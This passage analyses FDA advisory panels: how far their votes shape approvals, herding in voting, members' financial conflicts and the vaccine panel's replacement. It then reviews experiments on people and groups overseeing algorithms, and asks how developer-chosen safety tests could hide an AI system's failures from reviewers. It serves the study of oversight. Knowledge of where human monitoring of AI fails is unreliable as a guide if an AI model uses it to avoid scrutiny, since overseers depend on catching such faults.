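Close votes offer another possible test. The evidence behind a 7–6 vote is probably much like the evidence behind a 6–7 vote, so if FDA responded very differently to the two, that would suggest that the majority itself influences its decision. But there are few such votes to study, and officials who attended the meeting already know that the panel was split. In Daval and colleagues' sample, FDA approved four of the five drugs on which the panel tied, but five cases are too few to support any conclusion.

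Forrest and colleagues searched for research published since 1990 on what influences FDA's approval decisions apart from clinical trial data. They found 15 studies, all observational, and only one, by Lavertu and Weimer, was designed to estimate the influence of panel votes. Using data from 1997 to 2006, Lavertu and Weimer modelled whether FDA consulted a panel, what it decided, and how long the decision took. The larger the share of members who voted for approval, the more likely FDA was to approve the drug, and the sooner it did so. The president's party made no difference to how FDA treated the advice.

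This is better evidence of influence than an agreement rate because it accounts for other factors that might affect approval, such as whether a drug had priority status. It still does not prove influence, because strong trial results would both win more votes and speed up approval, even if no official looked at the vote. A study cannot rule out this explanation unless it fully accounts for the strength of the evidence.

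### When FDA overrules a panel

The best-known case of FDA rejecting a panel's advice is its approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, which no panel member had voted for. The panel was not persuaded that trials run by the drug's maker, Biogen, showed a slower decline in patients. FDA used accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on a substitute measure while the company continues to test whether patients benefit. The measure in this case was the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

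The panel met the first two conditions of meaningful oversight because it found a serious weakness in the evidence and said so in public. Its vote did not stop the approval. But the decision drew strong criticism, and a congressional inquiry found that FDA had followed an "atypical" review process and collaborated inappropriately with Biogen. Aaron Kesselheim, a panel member and co-author of Daval and colleagues' study, resigned over the approval.

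Between 2010 and 2021, FDA approved ten new drugs, including Aduhelm, despite unfavourable panel votes, according to a study by Daval, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim described in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022). The researchers thought FDA's published reply to the Aduhelm panel could be a model for future cases, regardless of their view of the approval.

Other cases received less attention. Panels voted to delay the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results were available, and FDA approved both without waiting. In 2016 FDA approved eteplirsen, for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after an unfavourable panel vote. FDA's scientific reviewers had reached a similar conclusion to the panel's, but Forrest and colleagues note that the head of the agency's drug centre overruled them too, after raising the concern that a refusal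 might threaten the manufacturer's finances.

### Asking less often

A panel cannot influence a decision that the agency never refers to it. Panels reviewed more than half of the new drugs that FDA approved in 2010 and 59 percent of those it approved in 2011, but only 6 percent in 2021. Even if FDA had followed every panel vote in 2021, 94 percent of the new drugs it approved that year would still not have gone before a panel.

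Drug panels met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Daval and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline, including the resources needed to prepare for meetings and greater reliance on FDA's own reviewers. The COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed, but it cannot explain much, because FDA could hold meetings online and the decline had begun years earlier. The agreement rate did not fall along with the number of meetings, so that rate alone does not show the most important change in how FDA used its panels.

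In 2025, FDA's leaders made the change explicit. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs, which he considered redundant and a lot of work for both companies and FDA. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* also reported critics' objection that the move would shield FDA's decisions from public scrutiny. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* reported that committee meeting days fell 63 percent from 2024 to 2025.

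*Expertise at Risk* (Rangan, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 79 committees across the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes FDA, had been shut down and another 23 were inactive.

### Why agency heads convene panels

Research on other agencies suggests that leaders turn to panels when they distrust their own staff. Feinstein and Hemel compared 16 cabinet-level departments from 1997 to 2017. They used a survey of senior civil servants to place each department's permanent staff on a scale from liberal to conservative, then measured how active its policy advisory committees were. Departments with liberal staff held about 14 more committee meetings a year under a Republican president than under a Democratic one, while those with conservative staff held about 7 fewer. These differences are large relative to the average of 24 meetings a year per department.

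The results for creating and funding committees were in the same direction, although some were too uncertain to count as firm findings. The survey also dates from 2007 and 2008, so Feinstein and Hemel have to assume that the departments' politics stayed fairly stable for two decades. They give reasons for this, including low staff turnover and similar results from a 2014 survey.

Feinstein and Hemel found no sign that new members' politics followed those of Congress, even on committees that Congress had created. Committees lean towards the president's side instead, so an agency head whose staff resist a policy can get expert advice from people more likely to support it.

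Such a panel may have influence. In two of Feinstein and Hemel's four case studies, at the Pentagon under President Clinton and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention under President George W. Bush, political appointees used committees to carry out policies that permanent staff opposed. In a third, at Immigration and Customs Enforcement under President Obama, the staff defeated a committee's attempts at reform. The fourth, at the Environmental Protection Agency under President Trump, was still unresolved when they wrote.

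A panel can also strengthen the staff's position. In 2001 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Christine Todd Whitman, asked a panel to check her staff's findings on arsenic in drinking water. The panel confirmed them, and she adopted a stricter limit. A simple count of agreements would not distinguish this case from the one at the Pentagon, where the panel helped to defeat the staff.

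### Expert panels that do not vote

In 2025, while the FDA held fewer advisory committee meetings, its commissioner, Martin Makary, began convening what the agency called "expert panels". The early panels covered antidepressants in pregnancy, hormone therapy for menopause, infant formula and talc. Makary and his deputy, Sara Brenner, usually moderated them, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *FDA ‘Expert Panels’ Raise Concerns of Evading Regulations, Ethics*.

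These panels look like advisory committees, but their members appear once, give short individual talks and do not discuss questions from FDA. FDA also does not screen members for conflicts of interest beforehand. Daval and Kesselheim set out these differences in a 2026 article, which Craven (2026) summarises in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*. They argue that FDA seems to have handpicked many speakers for views it already knew, and is therefore asking for advice after making up its mind.

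In July 2025, speakers on the hormone therapy panel presented their opinions one after another, without deliberating or making a joint recommendation. That November, when FDA asked manufacturers to remove the most prominent warnings from these products, Makary said the change was "based on" the panel. If Daval and Kesselheim are right about how FDA chose the speakers, FDA settled the outcome when it invited them, and the agreement between panel and agency is not evidence that the panel influenced the decision.

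The panels may also be unlawful, if the Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to them. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the Act covers a group only if the agency seeks the group's collective advice, rather than advice from its individual members. FDA's website says that "individual experts may offer their recommendations", and Daval and Kesselheim suspect that the agency chose this wording to stay outside the Act. They think a court could still find that the panels are in effect advisory committees, because FDA uses them to give its decisions the same legitimacy.

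They also argue that FDA may not be free to abandon the meetings it has stopped holding, because the law requires committees on new drugs to meet "regularly and at appropriate intervals". Kanter agrees that the expert panels are probably unlawful but doubts that a lawsuit would achieve much. She told Craven that few people have enough at stake to bring one, and that a victory might force FDA to screen members and publish papers without stopping it from using panels to justify decisions it has already made.

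The legal argument depends on the difference between a panel that deliberates and a series of separate talks, and that difference also matters for detecting faults. When a panel deliberates, a statistician can challenge a doctor's reading of a trial, and both may change their minds before they vote. Members who only give separate talks can't do this, and FDA is free to cite the speakers it agrees with.

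The FDA resumed committee votes on individual products in 2026. In July, a committee voted on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to *This Week at FDA*, a news column from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Later that month, a formal committee also narrowly backed wider use of four peptides. Another July edition of the column reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before that meeting. The panel's formal status and vote therefore did not settle doubts about its independence.

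On 30 September, FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new committee members. Kyle Diamantas, then acting commissioner, praised the panels' "independent expertise and rigorous scrutiny", but he left the post before showing how FDA would use the new members. By 1 December, the administration had again chosen Sara Brenner as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026).

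## What sways the members of a panel

Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory panels voted aloud in turn, so each heard the earlier votes. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting, and the change let researchers study whether a member's vote reflects the member's own judgment of the evidence. Others have studied whether members' financial ties, the information they receive or the officials who appoint them influence the vote.

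### Copying and honest agreement

Copying earlier votes can be sensible for a member and still harm the panel. Suppose each member has evidence that points to the right answer 80 percent of the time, and the first two members vote yes. A third member whose evidence points to no should still vote yes, because the first two votes reflect two pieces of evidence for yes and the third member has only one for no. The fourth member learns nothing from the third vote, so that member and everyone after face the same choice. The first two members will both be wrong 4 percent of the time, and the whole panel may follow them. If 11 such members voted independently, the majority would be wrong only about 1 percent of the time.

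Panel members who vote the same way may be copying one another, or they may all have found the same evidence convincing. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) uses the 2007 change from sequential to simultaneous voting to separate these explanations. It covers 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs from 1996 to 2014. Members who vote at the same moment cannot copy one another, so the votes after the change show how often members agree for other reasons. If the panels were otherwise alike, extra agreement before 2007 is a sign of copying. The order of the earlier votes gives a second clue, because copying makes a member's vote depend on the votes just before it. Seating determined that order, which was unrelated to members' education or to whether they were regular members.

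Votes were unanimous on 48 percent of questions under sequential voting and 29 percent under simultaneous voting. Newham and Midjord fitted a statistical model in which some members rely only on their own reading of the evidence and others also weigh earlier votes. They estimated that about half of members were willing to be swayed, but that earlier votes changed only about 9 percent of sequential votes. Temporary members, who have made up about half of recent drug panels, were more open to influence than regular ones (55 percent against 38 percent).

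Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, saw less copying in a smaller sample. They compared 38 votes by six drug committees before the change with 83 from afterwards. Unanimous votes fell from 45 to 36 percent, a difference that could easily be chance with so few votes. The share of votes with a majority of at least three quarters went from 69 to 71 percent. Urfalino and Costa think members mostly agreed because the evidence led them to the same view, while a few undecided or reluctant members went along with the rest.

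*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* covers an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings with simultaneous votes. Copying earlier speakers would not produce this pattern, but the sample includes only meetings where somebody dissented, so it omits any where everyone copied.

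### Why simultaneous voting may improve discussion

The voting rule can also change what members say before they vote. A member who expects to hear colleagues' votes before voting can stay quiet during the discussion and learn from those votes, but when everyone votes at the same time, members have to ask their questions first.

Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, tested this idea on transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. They used software that places words with similar meanings close together, then measured how widely the words spoken at each meeting were spread. Discussions ranged more widely after 2007. Members also directed 9.9 percent of their questions to one another, up from 8.0 percent, and speaking time became more equal.

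After adjusting for the type of product, the make-up of the panel and other differences, Chan and Markou estimated that the chance of a unanimous vote fell from about 45 to 32 percent. Wider discussion accounted for just over half of that fall, and the rest was small enough that it could be chance. This weakens Newham and Midjord's estimate that 9 percent of votes were copied, because their method assumes that members were equally well informed in both periods. If members discussed the evidence less thoroughly before 2007, some of the extra agreement came from that rather than from copying. Both explanations still support simultaneous voting.

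Chan and Markou also tried to measure whether panels gave better advice. Of the drugs that panels supported and FDA approved under the old rule, 8.6 percent (6 of 70) later left the market because of safety or efficacy problems, compared with 3.4 percent (5 of 145) under the new rule. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning (FDA's most serious label warning), the share that later received one fell from 33 to 9 percent.

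These figures make the new rule look somewhat better than it was, because the older drugs had more time for problems to appear. When Chan and Markou adjusted for time on the market, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically clear. Every committee changed its voting rule at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules during that period.

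### How the question shapes the answer

Members who vote the same way may be answering different questions. When members voted aloud, they could attach conditions to a "yes", and Urfalino and Costa found that chairs often counted a conditional yes as a plain one.

In November 2006, the FDA asked a panel whether the available data showed that the painkiller Celebrex was safe for treating juvenile rheumatoid arthritis. The panel voted eight to seven against, with one abstention. Four of the seven votes in favour applied only to short-term use, which was all the trial had covered. Another member asked to answer separately for short-term and long-term use, but the chair insisted on a yes or no, and the member voted no. If the chair had also insisted on this with the other four, and they had voted no, the result would have been 12 to 3 against.

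Electronic voting gave every "yes" the same meaning, but it stopped members from qualifying their votes. Abstentions rose from 0.5 to 4.1 percent of votes. Urfalino and Costa suspect that some members who would once have said "yes, but" now abstained or voted no. The later version of their paper, *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), argues that people had underestimated the effect of ending oral votes.

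The reform also made the wording of the question more important. Members can still explain themselves after the vote, but the headline result contains only their answers to the question FDA wrote. A panel could reasonably say that a chatbot is safe in the conditions tested, that it is safer than no treatment, and that nobody has shown it to be safe for general use. The verdict would depend on which of these the agency asked about.

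There is little direct evidence on how the wording of questions affects votes. In Chan and Markou's data, questions phrased in a product's favour were more likely to produce unanimous votes than questions phrased as concerns, but the difference could be due to chance, or to FDA phrasing its questions differently for doubtful products. In 1992 an Institute of Medicine committee considered making votes more informative by letting members answer on a scale from one to nine, but rejected the idea as "too novel and formalistic".

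### Money from the sponsor

The best-known dispute over panel members' finances followed a February 2005 meeting about three painkillers, Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 percent of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56 percent for members without such ties. Without the votes of members with ties, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

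Urfalino and Costa found that money only partly explained the votes. The panel supported Vioxx by 17 votes to 15, but four of the 17 were conditional on limits to the dose and length of treatment. The FDA did not follow the panel's narrow majorities. Within weeks it asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and it did not encourage Merck to bring back Vioxx.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 FDA drug meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial tie. The researchers compared the votes of people at the same meeting, who had all seen the same evidence. Only 23 meetings had both a divided vote on a product and a member with any tie. At those meetings, members with ties were about 10 percent more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug.

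Removing the members with ties would not have reversed the majority at any meeting. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 of 43 meetings, but this is weak evidence of bias, because removing anyone from a panel that mostly votes yes tends to shrink the margin. In testimony for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2024), an advocacy group, Lurie described the relationship he had found as "small".

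Members with ties to a competitor were 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug, although a competitor would usually want it rejected. Members with ties to the sponsor showed no clear difference, but that comparison covered only 11 meetings. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any industry tie might reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) is a much larger study, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It separated members who worked only for the sponsor from those who also worked for its competitors. (Pham-Kanter is Genevieve Kanter, who later criticised FDA's "expert panels".) The study reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable vote from members with ties to the odds from a member without ties. The last column below converts these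 ratios into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties has a 60 percent chance of supporting the drug.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (could be chance) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sponsor only, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 | 88% |

One explanation is that a consultant with a single client has more to lose than one with many clients, who does not depend on any one of them. But a company may also invite people onto its advisory board because they already believe in its product, in which case the payment would be a sign of their support and not its cause.

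### Do the best experts have ties?

Companies hire people who know the field, so a ban on financial ties could remove the members best able to find faults. The main evidence for this argument comes from *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019). Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one. Members' characteristics, such as expertise, predicted their votes better than conflicts did. Cooper and Golec also found that excluding members with conflicts made panels less expert and more inclined to vote for approval.

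The same researchers had earlier asked whether panels that included members with ties gave better advice. According to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds "Conflicts of Interest" Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee Votes* (2015), those panels' recommendations more often matched both FDA's decisions and the stock market's predictions. Neither match is a good test of whether a panel was right, because FDA can be wrong and investors may be predicting what FDA will do.

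Chan and Markou found that panels whose members had larger financial ties had wider-ranging discussions, which gives the reply some further support. But panels can often find expertise without so many ties. In Lurie and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 16 committees kept the rate of disclosed ties at or below 20 percent.

Expertise is therefore a reasonable argument for keeping members who have worked for several firms, whose votes Pham-Kanter could not distinguish from those of members without ties, but a poor one for seating a member of the sponsor's own advisory board. The choice may be harder in AI, because few people outside the leading companies have trained the largest models. That makes insiders' knowledge more valuable, but with so few companies, an expert is also more likely to have worked for only one.

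All of these studies are correlational, because nobody assigned financial ties to members at random. In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara collected data on members' degrees, areas of expertise, scientific contributions and financial ties, which helps to separate skill from bias. These data cannot fully account for what members believed before anyone paid them.

Studies that compare the votes of members with and without ties to the sponsor can also miss the influence members have on each other. If a member with ties persuades three colleagues during the discussion, all four vote the same way, and the study finds no difference between them. A member who leans towards approval may also be more accurate than the rest of the panel, if the others are too cautious. Researchers would need to know which drugs deserved approval to tell whether this was so.

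### Patients, consumers and public speakers

Members also hear from public speakers, whose financial ties receive less scrutiny. Researchers collected 1,481 public testimonies from 155 FDA panel meetings held from 2015 to 2023, almost ten per meeting. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose their financial ties but does not require it.

In Lurie and colleagues' sample, 284 of the 771 speakers (37 percent) disclosed a tie, a higher rate than among panel members. Of the ties that speakers described, 89 percent were with the sponsor, and sponsors had flown speakers to the meeting on 47 occasions. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a hearing on a drug made by Sprout Pharmaceuticals. Many of the speakers who urged approval had received money from Sprout for travel and other expenses, or represented groups in a coalition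 that campaigned for the drug.

Some advocates sit on the panel itself. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received drug company money that year. At 11 percent, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. These links to sponsor-funded groups often went undisclosed at the meetings. About 2 percent of the space on FDA's disclosure form is for such matters, under the heading "Other Involvements".

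Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether this funding affected votes. Newham and Midjord found that patient representatives were about 5 percentage points more likely than other members to vote yes, and consumer representatives about 9 points less likely. Patients may be more willing to accept risks because they have the disease, so the difference is not evidence that companies bought their support. But an agency can shift a close vote by choosing which kinds of members to invite, even if every member is honest.

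### More paper than anyone can read

Members also tend to vote in line with the opinion of FDA's own reviewers. Newham and Midjord scored that opinion as negative, neutral or positive for each question. Members were 14 percentage points less likely to vote yes when the opinion was negative than when it was neutral, and 18 points more likely when it was positive. As with the match between panels' votes and FDA's decisions, this could be because one group influenced the other or because both interpreted the same trial results in the same way.

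A sponsor can also influence reviewers, without lying or hiding anything, by giving them too much information. The law professor Wendy Wagner described this in 2010 as "information capture". Under US law, an agency making a rule has to consider what outsiders send it, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Companies therefore have good reason to send in everything they have. Groups with fewer staff cannot keep up and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from the companies it regulates.

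Wagner was writing about agencies' full-time staff. An advisory panel is probably more vulnerable, because its members have other jobs and only a few weeks to read the papers. Outsiders who might help them have even less time. Public Citizen, in its *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting*, asked FDA to publish briefing papers five to seven business days before a meeting instead of two.

The same problem could easily arise with AI. The safety test report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was about 120 pages long. A document of that length is useful to specialists, but a panel that received several of them, along with test logs, could spend all its time on what the company chose to measure and never consider what it left out.

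AI developers also have more control over the evidence than drug companies do. A drug company runs its own trials but must measure outcomes that doctors already recognise, such as deaths or scores on a standard depression scale, and the FDA can refuse a trial that measures the wrong thing. Few such standards exist for AI. The developer often writes the test questions, decides which answers count as failures, chooses which version of the model to test and sets how hard the testers try to make it misbehave.

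Suppose a company sends its chatbot 500 blunt requests for help with self-harm and reports that it responded safely to 99 percent of them. A panel could check every transcript and confirm the figure, but still not know how the chatbot responds to a user who reveals a crisis gradually over a long conversation. The problem is the choice of test, so disclosing the full results would not fix it. The panel needs a member who knows how such systems fail and can ask for a different test. Someone other than the developer should write at least part of that test.

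### Replacing the whole panel

Appointments can change a panel's advice faster than persuasion can. On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive which vaccines. He said the committee was full of conflicts of interest. Later that year Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie reported that the share of the committee's members with a declared conflict had fallen from 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024.

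Kennedy named eight new members two days after the dismissals, including prominent critics of vaccines. One withdrew, and the other seven met later that month. They heard a presentation on thimerosal, a preservative in some flu vaccines, from a former leader of Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy once chaired. A CDC staff review that found no link between thimerosal and autism disappeared from the agency's website before the vote. The panel recommended that people receive only flu vaccines without the preservative.

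In December 2025 the panel, by then larger, voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. If the mother had tested negative for the virus, parents would decide with a doctor. The CDC adopted the change within two weeks. A study of agreement rates would count this as an agency following its panel, although the official in charge of the agency had chosen the panel's members only months before. The CDC had also recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases. In January 2026 it cut that number to 11 without waiting for a panel vote.

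The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in Boston suspended the appointments of 13 members and put the reconstituted panel's votes on hold. He found that Kennedy had probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires panels to be balanced.

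## Experiments on people and groups who supervise algorithms

A panel whose members have no ties to the sponsor can still be swayed by the AI system it is reviewing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Researchers found both errors among users of older automated systems, such as those in aviation. They have since run many experiments on people who review an algorithm's advice, including a few with groups of reviewers.

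### The case against human oversight

Many governments allow an agency to use an algorithm as long as a person can overrule it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that take this approach and concluded that the safeguard seldom works. Some of these policies forbid only fully automated decisions, so an agency can comply with a token human signature. Others call for "meaningful" oversight, but none of those define the term.

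Green cites evidence that people err both by trusting algorithms too much and by overruling them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, so a high rate of overruling does not prove good oversight. Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. He acknowledges one exception, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

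Green argues that ineffective oversight is worse than none because it reassures the public about a faulty algorithm and shifts blame from the officials who chose the algorithm to the junior staff who were supposed to catch its mistakes.

Green's argument covers people who decide whether to follow an individual output, and he sets aside public task forces and similar bodies. But his remedy looks much like the work of a panel. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can supervise it, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. The reviewers would have a veto, which advisory panels lack. The experiments Green cites did not test whether such a review would catch more faults.

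### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

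When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. The table shows two tasks from one of the experiments. The last column shows how often the person, the AI or both would be right, calculated as if their errors were unrelated. A person who always knew whether to trust the AI would get this score.

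| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | With perfect judgement about when to trust the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when a system is wrong. If so, reviewers will contribute least when the system is much better than they are, which is discouraging for any panel that examines individual decisions by an advanced system.

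The average result that Vaccaro and colleagues found is less discouraging for a panel that reviews a whole system, because the panel's task is to find out where the system fails. In over 95 percent of the arrangements they studied, a person instead made the final decision on each case after seeing the AI's advice. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement.

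A more recent experiment had a better outcome. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings that courts make when a defendant fails to respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers with AI help generally did better than unaided reviewers or the AI alone. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some. They assessed each legal requirement separately, which may have helped because checking one requirement against the file is easier than judging a whole case.

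### Overseers who know that a system discriminates

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

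About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had advice from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" system that did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told participants which system they had, warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them what it favoured.

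Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic system they favoured men. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues do not attribute this to automation bias. Participants were reluctant to follow either system. Even when a system rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The generic system still reversed the direction of their gender bias.

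The researchers had already pointed out the fault, so participants did not need to detect it. But they had little reason to act on it, since their pay depended on the applicants' performance and they lost nothing by discriminating. In interviews with 13 participants afterwards, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would perform if asked to look for discrimination and rewarded for finding it. An outside panel could have an advantage here if its members do not depend on the organisation they are reviewing.

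The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), called for a shift from individual overseers to a wider system that includes continuous monitoring of the results.

### What happens when a group decides

Panels deliberate, so experiments on groups are the closest to their situation. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used. Ninety-three worked alone, and the rest formed 92 groups of two or three that discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

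| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Rejected the AI's advice when it was wrong | 47% | 32% |
| Rejected the AI's advice when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Made the correct prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Discussing the algorithm's advice in a group made people more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, so groups were about as accurate as individuals (the small difference could be chance). Neither was good at telling right advice from wrong. Individuals rejected wrong advice only 10 percentage points more often than right advice, and groups only 8 points more often.

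Adding up individual opinions would not produce this effect. If three people each followed wrong advice 53 percent of the time and voted independently, the majority would follow it about 54 percent of the time, far below the 68 percent in the experiment. The way groups used the AI's prediction may be one reason for the difference. In the chat logs, some groups opened by discussing the prediction, and others used it to break a deadlock. One member asked, "Should we go with the machine?" The rule that everyone had to agree probably encouraged this. Members of an FDA panel can vote against each other, so they have less need for a tiebreaker.

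Discussion had some benefits. Individuals' predictions were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while for groups the gap was less than 2 points. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the AI's advice. Groups whose members had different ways of judging defendants relied on the AI less than uniform groups did, but were no more accurate.

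By contrast, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* that teams appeared to rely on an AI less than individuals did. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 of whom worked alone with the AI while the others formed six teams of four. The "AI" was a simulation that gave right answers to the first nine puzzles, to build trust, and wrong answers to six of the remaining ten. Talking to other people improved performance more than the AI's advice did.

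Six teams are too few to outweigh 92 groups, but the tasks differed in a way that could explain the conflict. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can do that with a prediction about a stranger's future, so a group that disagrees has little evidence besides the machine's prediction. The students also recorded their own answers before they saw the AI's, which gave each team several independent views to discuss. If the difference in tasks explains the conflict, deliberation will reduce over-reliance when members can demonstrate an error to one another and spread it when they cannot.

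### Adding a dissenter

A group can also assign someone to argue against the prevailing view. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this role to GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model. They again asked groups to predict reoffending, but this time they built a fault into the AI that advised the groups by leaving Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences out of its training data. Its predictions were correct for 37.5 percent of those defendants and 62.5 percent of the others. The practice cases included no defendants from the omitted group, so participants had no warning of the fault.

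The 120 groups had either no devil's advocate or one of four versions. The devil's advocate challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view, and it either asked questions only at the start or joined in throughout the discussion. Only the version that challenged the AI throughout improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and it barely passed the usual threshold. This is weak evidence, because testing four versions made it more likely that one would pass by chance.

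The improvement also came mostly in cases where the defendant was similar to those in the AI's training data. No version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong advice, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that a devil's advocate will expose a hidden fault. Chiang and colleagues note that they gave the language model no information about the AI's training data. With that information, it might have asked better questions.

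Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' contributions less useful than members of groups without a devil's advocate did. If an agency chose its procedures by asking panel members how well a meeting had gone, it could easily drop the procedure that worked best.

Advisory panel members may also consult several AI tools, and agreement among the tools can mislead them. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments in which people received advice from panels of AIs. People were more accurate with a small panel than with a single AI, but a larger panel did not improve their accuracy further. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

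### Explanations that persuade without informing

In experiments, explanations have often failed to stop people from trusting machines too readily, though they should help if people do so because they can't see how the machines work. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's advice more even when it was wrong, and one in which the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In another study, people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its errors. Across their 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

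Practice may not solve the problem either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in the field, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even though they used it over several rounds and had an explanation of how it worked.

A likely reason is that an explanation gives people grounds for agreeing, and the grounds for a wrong answer can sound as good as those for a right one. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how much each characteristic, including gender, had added to an applicant's score. From this they could see what the system was doing, but not whether they should overrule it.

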